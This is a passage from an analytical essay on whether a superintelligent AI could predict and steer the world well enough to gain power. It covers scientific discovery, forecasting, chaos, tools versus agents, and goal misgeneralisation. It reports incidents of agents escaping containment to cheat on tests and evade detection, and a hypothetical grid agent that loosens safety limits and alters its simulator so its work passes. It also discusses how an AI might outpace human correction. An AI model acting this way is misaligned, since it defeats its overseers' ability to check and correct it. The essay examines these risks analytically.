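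Einstein started instead from the idea that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box, such as a lift, who could not tell gravity from acceleration, and he concluded that the two are locally the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this idea by imagining physical sensations, which a system that has only read about falling can't do.

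Zahavy thinks a language model could not have proposed Einstein's new assumptions, but could have done much of the other work. It might notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across empty space, conflicts with the theory of electric and magnetic fields. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive the equations, and might even have done so faster than he did. By 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they discarded them because a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging gravity made them think the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy thinks a current system could find such an error by dropping the assumptions one at a time.

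The history supports Zahavy better than it supports the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. Physicists before Einstein knew that an object's resistance to being pushed always matched its weight, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory assumed this pattern without explaining it. The pattern caused no failed predictions, so a system that looked only for errors would have ignored it, but one that looked for shorter descriptions might have searched for the reason two separate quantities always agreed.

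Zahavy answers that the theory looked simple only once it was finished. It became far more complicated during its development, and a system that prefers brevity would have patched Newton's theory instead. This seems right for a system that takes the shortest option at every step, but it is less convincing for one that can keep developing several unpromising theories to see how they turn out. It is also not obvious that the jump requires sensations. The thought experiment with the box takes only a few sentences to describe, and a system that could write those sentences could also reason about them.

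General relativity is also an unusual case. Darwin had plenty of evidence for natural selection, so a machine looking for that theory would not have lacked data. And if Zahavy is right about Einstein, an exceptional reasoner found the correct theory years before most of the evidence for it was available. That would give some support to those who, like Yudkowsky in the dispute about the falling apple, expect a lot from pure thought.

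As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world in which it can act. It could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens inside. The proposal is specifically about physical science. Zahavy allows that in mathematics, abstract objects might take the place of the physical world.

### Models that know nothing after 1900 or 1930

A more direct test of whether a language model could make Einstein's jump is to train one only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), describes several early attempts at such tests.

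Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla described puzzling observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. But the model usually failed, and it tended to imitate the style of physicists from the period without connecting the phenomena. It didn't get to general relativity even when Hla gave it the thought experiment about the lift, which was the hard part according to Zahavy.

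The model was small, with about 3.3 billion weights trained on some 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla published several versions, and it is hard to be sure what text the others were trained on. The notes for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* mention that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and the notes for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* give 1905 as the cutoff for its additional physics text. By then Max Planck had introduced packets of energy, and Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that special relativity would reinterpret. A model's remark about pulses of light would be less impressive if its training text might have included Planck's work.

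A larger project has had similar trouble. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Later facts can enter such a collection through a wrong catalogue date or a modern introduction to an old book. The team built a filter to catch anachronisms, but the model still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang adds that it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. To train it for conversation, the team also used current Claude models to judge its replies and chat with it, which gave modern ideas another route into the model.

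Old text is also poor training material because software has to read it from scanned pages, and the results can be close to gibberish. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

So far the researchers have tested their models on easier problems than relativity. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the surprise levelled off. They also gave their models a few example programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The models could write single lines and make small changes to the examples. In one case, a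 model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. This is a small but real example of carry-over, since hardly anything in the model's training text could have been about programming. Performance on the programming tasks improved slowly as the models got larger.

The failures are weak evidence about today's strongest AI systems. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as able as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model was also no use for research in mathematics or physics. A more capable model needs more text than survives from before 1911, and every existing capable model was trained on text about relativity. A success would also be hard to trust without strong proof that no later text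 had leaked into the training data.

Testing a system on invented laws avoids leakage, because no book can contain the answer. ARIA, a British research agency, has done this in trials that put AI scientists into simulated worlds. The weakness of any such test is that people write the laws, and a system that has read a lot of physics may be good at guessing the kinds of laws people tend to invent.

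### New theorems

Open problems in mathematics are a better test in one respect, because the strongest systems can attempt them and the answers can't have leaked into the training data if nobody knew them. The systems did extremely well in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025.

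The technology site ifanr's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) describes two of the year's results. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about half a century, in three pages. The conjecture is about networks of points and lines that stay in one piece if any single line is removed. According to the conjecture, every such network has a set of closed loops in which each line belongs to exactly two loops. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because each edge lies on the border of exactly two faces, so the borders of the six faces form such a set. The difficulty was to prove that a set exists for every such network, including those that have no faces.

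In the other result, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A simple test shows whether such formulas can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture said that if formulas pass this test in the same way everywhere, other formulas of the same kind can always undo them completely. The counterexample passes the test in this way, but no formulas of this kind can undo it. It is very short, and anyone who knows some algebra can check it.

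By djbinder's count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that machines are just good at searching for counterexamples. Mullainathan, whose orbit study made him doubt that AI finds general laws, was impressed when an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions and hadn't relied on brute force. He added that the system was still combining ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein.

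These results settle part of the question about carry-over. General systems learned from human-written proofs and then proved results that nobody had been able to prove. They did so across much of mathematics, so they had learned methods that work on new problems, not just the answers to old ones. None of the narrow systems achieved this much. It is less clear whether the general systems can make the kind of jump Zahavy has in mind, since people had already posed the problems and defined the terms. ifanr argues that AI still can't come up with the next great conjecture. But a hard proof often needs a new concept along the way, and Mullainathan's comment suggests that the systems can supply at least modest ones.

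Success in mathematics may not extend to the rest of the world, because checking a proof requires no new observations. A computer can verify each step, so a system can try thousands of ideas, discard the bad ones and learn from the good ones. Einstein had to wait until 1919 for an eclipse that could test his prediction about starlight. An AI with a new theory of physics would often have to wait as well, or persuade somebody to build an instrument. Unlike a proved theorem, a rule about investors or voters can also stop working as soon as they change their behaviour.

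## Which parts of the world can be predicted

A machine could know every law of nature and still be unable to predict very much. The opposite view goes back at least to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant. If it could also analyse these facts, he wrote, nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. In a world as orderly as Laplace supposed, any system closer to this demon than people are should have an advantage at almost everything.

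The moderate version of the argument about power requires only that the world be predictable enough to give a machine an advantage if it corrects its predictions often. This is far less predictability than Laplace's demon would require.

### Errors that double

Laplace assumed his demon had perfect measurements, which nobody can make. Imperfect measurements hardly matter when predicting a planet's position over a human lifetime, because a small error stays fairly small. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

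Suppose each bounce off a round pin in a pinball machine multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five. An error as wide as an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. That is enough to turn a hit on the next pin into a miss. Extra intelligence would not remove the initial error, because according to quantum mechanics nobody can know an object's exact position and exact speed at the same time.

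The time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages is its prediction horizon. If errors grow at a constant rate k, an error is e^(kt) times its original size after a time t. It reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate after

T = (1/k) ln(tolerable error / initial error).

For example, suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so k is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 degrees can predict ten days ahead, because the error reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and would extend the horizon from 10 days to about 30. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more days.

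Some writers on AI risk conclude that even a superintelligence could achieve only limited success at tasks that depend on predicting a chaotic system. People may be such systems. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether this makes a whole brain's decisions unpredictable. If it does, a machine could not predict exactly what someone would do next month, however much data it had about them.

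Averages are often predictable even in chaotic systems. Anyone with old weather records can estimate the odds of rain in London on a particular day next June, even though nobody can say whether it will rain that day. But in some chaotic systems, the averages also drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### Ten days of weather

Weather is the standard example of chaos, and people who use chaos as an objection to superintelligence sometimes say that forecasts become useless after about ten days. AI models now do much of the forecasting. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko et al., 2026) describes a Google model that produces a new global forecast every hour. Each forecast covers 15 days and consists of 64 possible versions of the coming weather, so users can see how uncertain it is. The model set a new record for probabilistic forecasts in this range, though a 15-day forecast is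 much vaguer on the last day than on the first.

The AI models don't outperform physics-based ones everywhere. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems run by ECMWF, the European weather centre. The AI system predicted wind speeds better than the physics-based one in the tropics and north of them, but worse in the far south.

Beyond two weeks, forecasters usually give the chance that a whole week will be unusually warm or wet, rather than the weather on a given day. ECMWF launched a competition for such forecasts in 2025. According to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), a machine-learning entry called MicroDuet came first that autumn for every variable and every period. It beat the models of six national and international weather agencies, as well as 34 other teams. The ten-day figure is therefore too low for some purposes,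 though these longer-range forecasts are less detailed.

How much further ahead forecasts could reach depends on whether k is constant. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in instruments would extend forecasts by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, halving each time, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at roughly two weeks.

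Vonich and Hakim dispute this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They ran GraphCast, an earlier Google model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, but they cut the error on day ten by 86% on average. In a set of 61 forecasts that they fitted to 32 days of weather, some skill remained until day 33.

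Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to only the first 14 days of weather, the advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30. That is about 16 days after the last weather data used in the fit, which is close to the usual two-week limit.

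The adjustments also made up for some of GraphCast's own mistakes. They reduced its error on day four by 62%, but the same starting conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the original starting conditions and made small changes to GraphCast's weights. The forecasts improved by a similar amount.

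Large-scale weather may therefore be predictable for longer than two weeks, but it is hard to say how much longer. The version of GraphCast used in these experiments divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide near the equator, which are too coarse to represent the individual clouds that worried Lorenz.

### Fields where experts can learn

Forecasters of human affairs have no equation for the next election, so they have to rely on cues. Kahneman and Klein call a field "high-validity" if it has stable cues to later events or to the results of possible actions, which they think reliable intuition requires. They rate medicine and firefighting fairly high on this scale, and the prices of individual stocks and long-term political forecasts close to zero.

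A field can have high validity and still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, where the best move reliably improves the odds but can still lose. A machine could therefore do well in a war without being able to predict how any one battle would end.

Long-term politics is hard to predict partly because small accidents can have enormous effects. Kahneman and Klein ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The chance of all three being female was about one in eight. The century would surely have been very different, in ways nobody can specify.

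Validity also depends on the forecaster's tools, as Sotala points out, so a machine might still be able to predict outcomes in a field where human experts fail. Those outcomes might also be unpredictable for any forecaster. To tell these cases apart, researchers can give many capable forecasters the same rich data and see whether any succeed.

### Predicting a child's life

Researchers did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues published in 2020. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 American families who had a child around 2000. The study had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected until the child was nine. In the challenge, 160 teams used this information to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

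The predictions were poor. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula that used only four facts about each family did almost as well as the most complicated methods. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, whatever technique they used.

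To find out why, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families. In a 2024 paper, they distinguish errors that nobody could have avoided with the available data from errors that a larger sample would have reduced. Events after the age of nine had changed some children's lives. Other children's outcomes depended on things the surveys had not asked about or had measured badly. The sample of a few thousand families was also too small to show how thousands of facts combine.

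A more intelligent machine working from the same surveys might have reduced the last kind of error, but it couldn't have done much about the others. A machine that could read the families' messages and bank records would have more of the information the surveys missed. To account for later events, it would have to keep monitoring the families and updating its forecast. These gains would come more from access to people's lives than from intelligence.

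The result counts heavily against the strong version of the argument, in which a machine predicts people in detail from little data. It counts less against the moderate version, because a government could predict fairly well how many families would face eviction next year even if it could not predict which ones.

### People who forecast well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-term forecasts about politics and economics, and found them no more accurate than ordinary newspaper readers' forecasts. He then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to predict nearer events, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014. The project selected the most accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters. They did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

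Tetlock's team scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for each outcome, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the errors are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.28. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other volunteers. Someone who always gave a 65% probability to the outcome that then happened would score 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57% would score 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07, which corresponds to 81%. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away.

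The superforecasters' methods were fairly ordinary. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether anyone could still detect it after so many years. Then he listed the ways polonium could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals, and someone planting it after Arafat's death to make Israel look guilty. Each additional route made a positive result more likely.

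Knowing a field well seems to add surprisingly little to forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters and by specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

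Rare shocks are hard for anyone to predict. Tetlock has no evidence that superforecasters can foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he thinks they could have forecast much of what followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Someone who is no better than others at foreseeing a crisis could still gain an advantage by understanding its consequences first.

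### Machines against superforecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with these forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests both on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The institute estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that language models would draw level in November 2026. But its July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was already statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The most accurate system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

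Some of the questions are about data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, where machines have an advantage because they can look up many figures. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern events with no close precedent. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these as well.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were but accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The humans' result on market questions is also based on only 57 questions.

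The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions on subjects such as petrol prices and company filings, all of which had answers within months. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

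For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means they did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the right outcome if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals said 80% |
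|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he has also begun working with an AI forecasting company in that time.

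These contests reward forecasts of what will happen in the next few weeks or months. Anyone making plans also needs to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the best superforecasters were still ahead.

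Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner if a third factor causes both events, as with yellow teeth and lung cancer. A recession might help the opposition win an election and also weaken the economy the following year, but keeping the opposition out of office would not help the economy. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, to measure how well AI can tell causes from such correlations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country.

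AI has been hard for everyone to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and machine forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and it solved one. Forecasters who do well in other fields have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, perhaps because they assume that the world usually changes slowly.

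### How much better forecasts could get

Daniel Reeves argues that if machines now match the best people at prediction, they may soon level off, because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. He bases this on a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical formulas by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenue.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. World events aren't balanced this way, which makes them easier to predict. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On Metaculus, professional forecasters have beaten that baseline by 0.13.

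The essay then gives three rough guesses for the score of the best forecaster that could exist, on a scale where professional forecasters score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. The limit is about 56 if the remaining gain is like the step from simple formulas to prediction markets, and 65 if it is like the step from ordinary superforecasters to the best team. A comparison with chess, where computers kept improving long after they overtook people, gives 85.

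If a good market gives an event a 50% chance and the event is going to happen, these limits correspond to average forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62%. These figures are, by the essay's own account, guesses based on loose analogies, but they give an idea of what a superhuman forecaster might look like. It would still be unsure about most things, and its small advantage on each question would add up only if it could act on a great many questions.

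Sotala replies to objections about prediction that the existence of a limit does not mean people are close to it. This evidence fits that reply reasonably well, since superforecasters showed that most educated people had been well below the limit. But several independent groups are now near the same level, and nobody has yet shown a large lead over the best of them on questions about world events. It may take another year or two of results to see whether the machines keep improving.

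### Steering instead of predicting

Defenders of the argument can accept all these limits and reply that an agent doesn't have to predict the world to control it. People can't tell whether next summer will be dry, so they build reservoirs, which help either way. Good pinball players try to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it, rather than calculate its path through the pins. Similarly, a capable AI could prefer plans that don't depend on anything it can't foresee.

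Frequent correction also shortens the forecasts that an agent needs. Suppose a spacecraft's error in position doubles every two days. After 20 days without correction, an error of one metre grows to about a kilometre. If its operators measure the position every day and correct it to within a metre, the error never exceeds about 1.4 metres. They need to forecast only one day ahead, and they can keep the spacecraft on course this way for years.

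Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA sent the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet, although it was designed for another purpose and had little fuel left. Engineers steered it there with small engine burns and several passes by the moon. They could do this only because they knew the laws of motion and the spacecraft's position very accurately.

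An AI that wanted power over people could use the same approach as chess players who win without planning the whole game. Gaining power this way is more like poker or warfare than long-range weather forecasting, so the failure of long-term political forecasts does not rule it out.

### Opponents who can correct too

However, steering requires continuing access. If the spacecraft loses its radio, its error starts doubling again and the earlier corrections soon make no difference. An AI that steered a company or an army would likewise need up-to-date information and a way to influence events. Its opponents could stop it by cutting off either one, even if they did not understand its plan.

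The spacecraft also had no one working against it. A person or device that can observe and correct quickly may cancel out what a much cleverer opponent does. A thermostat undoes the effect of an open window without information about who opened it or why. To keep the room cold, the opponent has to overpower the heating or disable the thermostat. In the same way, people who keep correcting a system can cancel a small push that would otherwise have changed its course.

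People can also make themselves harder to predict. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses the coin and shows whichever side comes up wins half the time on average, even against Laplace's demon, provided the demon cannot foresee the toss. Military patrols can vary their routes at random for the same reason.

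People can protect themselves against prediction by choosing at random, but only when their options are about equally good. A hospital or a power station cannot decide at random whether to operate each day. Institutions depend on routines that their members can predict, and an opponent can learn those routines too.

People cannot always correct course faster than a machine. A parliament may take months to respond to something that a machine can revise every minute. Inside a computer network, an AI could observe and adjust thousands of times before a person had finished reading the first warning. People have the advantage where they control something physical that the machine needs, such as its power supply, but they have to notice the problem while they still have that control.

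## From prediction to goals, experiments and action

A forecast changes very little until someone acts on it. The argument assumes that a machine, or someone using it, turns predictions into plans and carries them out. This assumption could fail because the machine has no goal, or because its plans depend on facts that nobody can learn without experiments.

### Being smart and wanting something

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker raises both objections. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People combine reasoning with a desire to dominate their rivals because natural selection gave them both. Pinker sees no reason to expect the same desire in a machine that did not evolve by competing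 with others.

Heylighen (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A thirsty animal looks for water because it has to keep itself alive, while a language model just stops if its electricity fails. Its goals come from its users' prompts. Heylighen also thinks that a model trained on human writing learns ordinary moral norms as well as facts. If someone asked it to maximise paperclip production, it would not suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer.

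These are good arguments against the idea that intelligence produces ambition by itself. But the premise does not require an ambitious machine, since a military commander or a thief could supply the goal. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "Don't build one", so a lot depends on what developers choose to build.

### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. For example, a driver who dislikes the route Google Maps shows can ignore it.

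Turning such a tool into an agent may take only a few lines of software. Developers now routinely connect language models to programs that execute the models' commands, and train the models by rewarding success at tasks. Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on economic grounds. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the system's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole process.

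The pressure to remove the supervisor therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes an AI an hour and a person then spends five minutes checking it. Dropping the check saves about 8% of the time. If a later AI does the job in one minute, dropping the check makes the process six times as fast.

The checks may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

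*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve an aim with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

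Gwern gives more weight to a second argument, that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to gather. For example, a medical trial whose organisers check the results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best possible agent should be at least as good as the best possible tool. However, today's models learned most of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, so a system can learn a lot without choosing its data. The economic argument is stronger, because customers are already buying agents.

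### Goals learned from data

Even if people supply the goals, a system may end up pursuing different ones. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from mid-2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Cheating still serves the goal someone set, in a perverse way. But some of the agents also coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks, which is harder to reconcile with Heylighen's view that an AI's goals come from its users.

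One possible explanation is that goal-seeking is itself a pattern in the data. Money, allies and staying alive help people whether they want to win an election or build a bridge. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) suggests that large neural networks may consistently discover this pattern and that training may reinforce it. A network that learned the pattern well enough to predict people might also start to pursue those intermediate goals itself. The paper offers no experiment to test this hypothesis.

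Heylighen and Bengio both think that models pick up human values from text. Heylighen is reassured by this because most published writing condemns crime, but Bengio worries that a model might also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Histories and novels also describe many successful seizures of power, so a model could learn more from them than to condemn crime.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also explain how training could settle on a simpler goal than the one its developers intended. They use a theory of Bayesian learning in which the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

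nℓ + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average loss per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the intended rule is "help people" and a simpler rule is "get their approval". The simpler rule has a loss 0.01 higher per example, but its λ is lower by 10. After 5,000 examples, its extra loss adds 50 to its total, while the intended rule's complexity adds 85, so the simpler rule wins. After 20,000 examples the figures are 200 and 99, and the intended rule wins.

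More data therefore helps, but developers have few examples of the situations that worry them most, such as those in which an AI could take control of something important. Real training only resembles this theory, although in one experiment small transformers approached a simpler solution before converging on a more complex one.

### Goals that leave something out

A goal can also be dangerous when the system learns it exactly as written. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imaginary agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent would be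 fairly safe, because engineers would reject its changes.

They prove a theorem about objectives that score only outcomes, whatever the agent did to reach them. The designers have true preferences r* and give the agent an approximation of them, r̂. They fix r̂ before the agent learns about its environment and never revise it. The agent then knows the environment and chooses whatever behaviour has the highest expected score under r̂. The theorem has two further conditions:

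- What the designers value has no connection with which outcomes the environment makes attainable.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

Under these conditions, the agent can reach an average true value of at least V, the safety threshold, only if the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r* is at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

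Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The number b is the average true value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The threshold V lies between b and the value that an untrained, harmless agent would achieve.

For example, if V is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the expression in square brackets is about 4, and the designers have to convey at least four million bits. That is only half a megabyte, which they could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and because that outcome would probably be unattainable, the designers would need to describe millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem is therefore alarming only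 if safe outcomes are extremely rare or hard to attain, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

The second condition is also unrealistic, because under it an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. The bound stays large if a whole group is about as hard to attain as a single outcome in it. But neither theorem directly covers most of today's models, whose weights stay fixed after training. These models don't explicitly maximise anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the models behave as if they did.

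The team also proves that an imperfect goal can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, and suggests that designers could keep revising the goal as they see what the agent does. Better pattern-finding can make the same flawed goal more dangerous, because the agent finds more ways to achieve it.

### A predictor without goals

If goals are the problem, developers could try to build a system that has none. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, calls his version of this idea Scientist AI. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that only computes the probabilities of answers to questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how it should work.

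The developers would first rewrite the training data to separate what people said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The system would treat this as evidence that the company made the statement, and would have to judge the product's safety from all the evidence. It would likewise try to explain a dictator's speech rather than imitate it.

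The core of the system, called the Predictor, would learn from these data to estimate how probable any statement is. A second component could suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, to improve the estimate. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the release was to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

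The most important rule is that training must never depend on the real-world effects of the Predictor's answers. Otherwise, developers could unintentionally select a system that gives false answers because of the effects those answers have. Under this rule, a Predictor could underestimate harm on exactly the questions where doing so would lead to catastrophe only by accident. If a catastrophe required 20 such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

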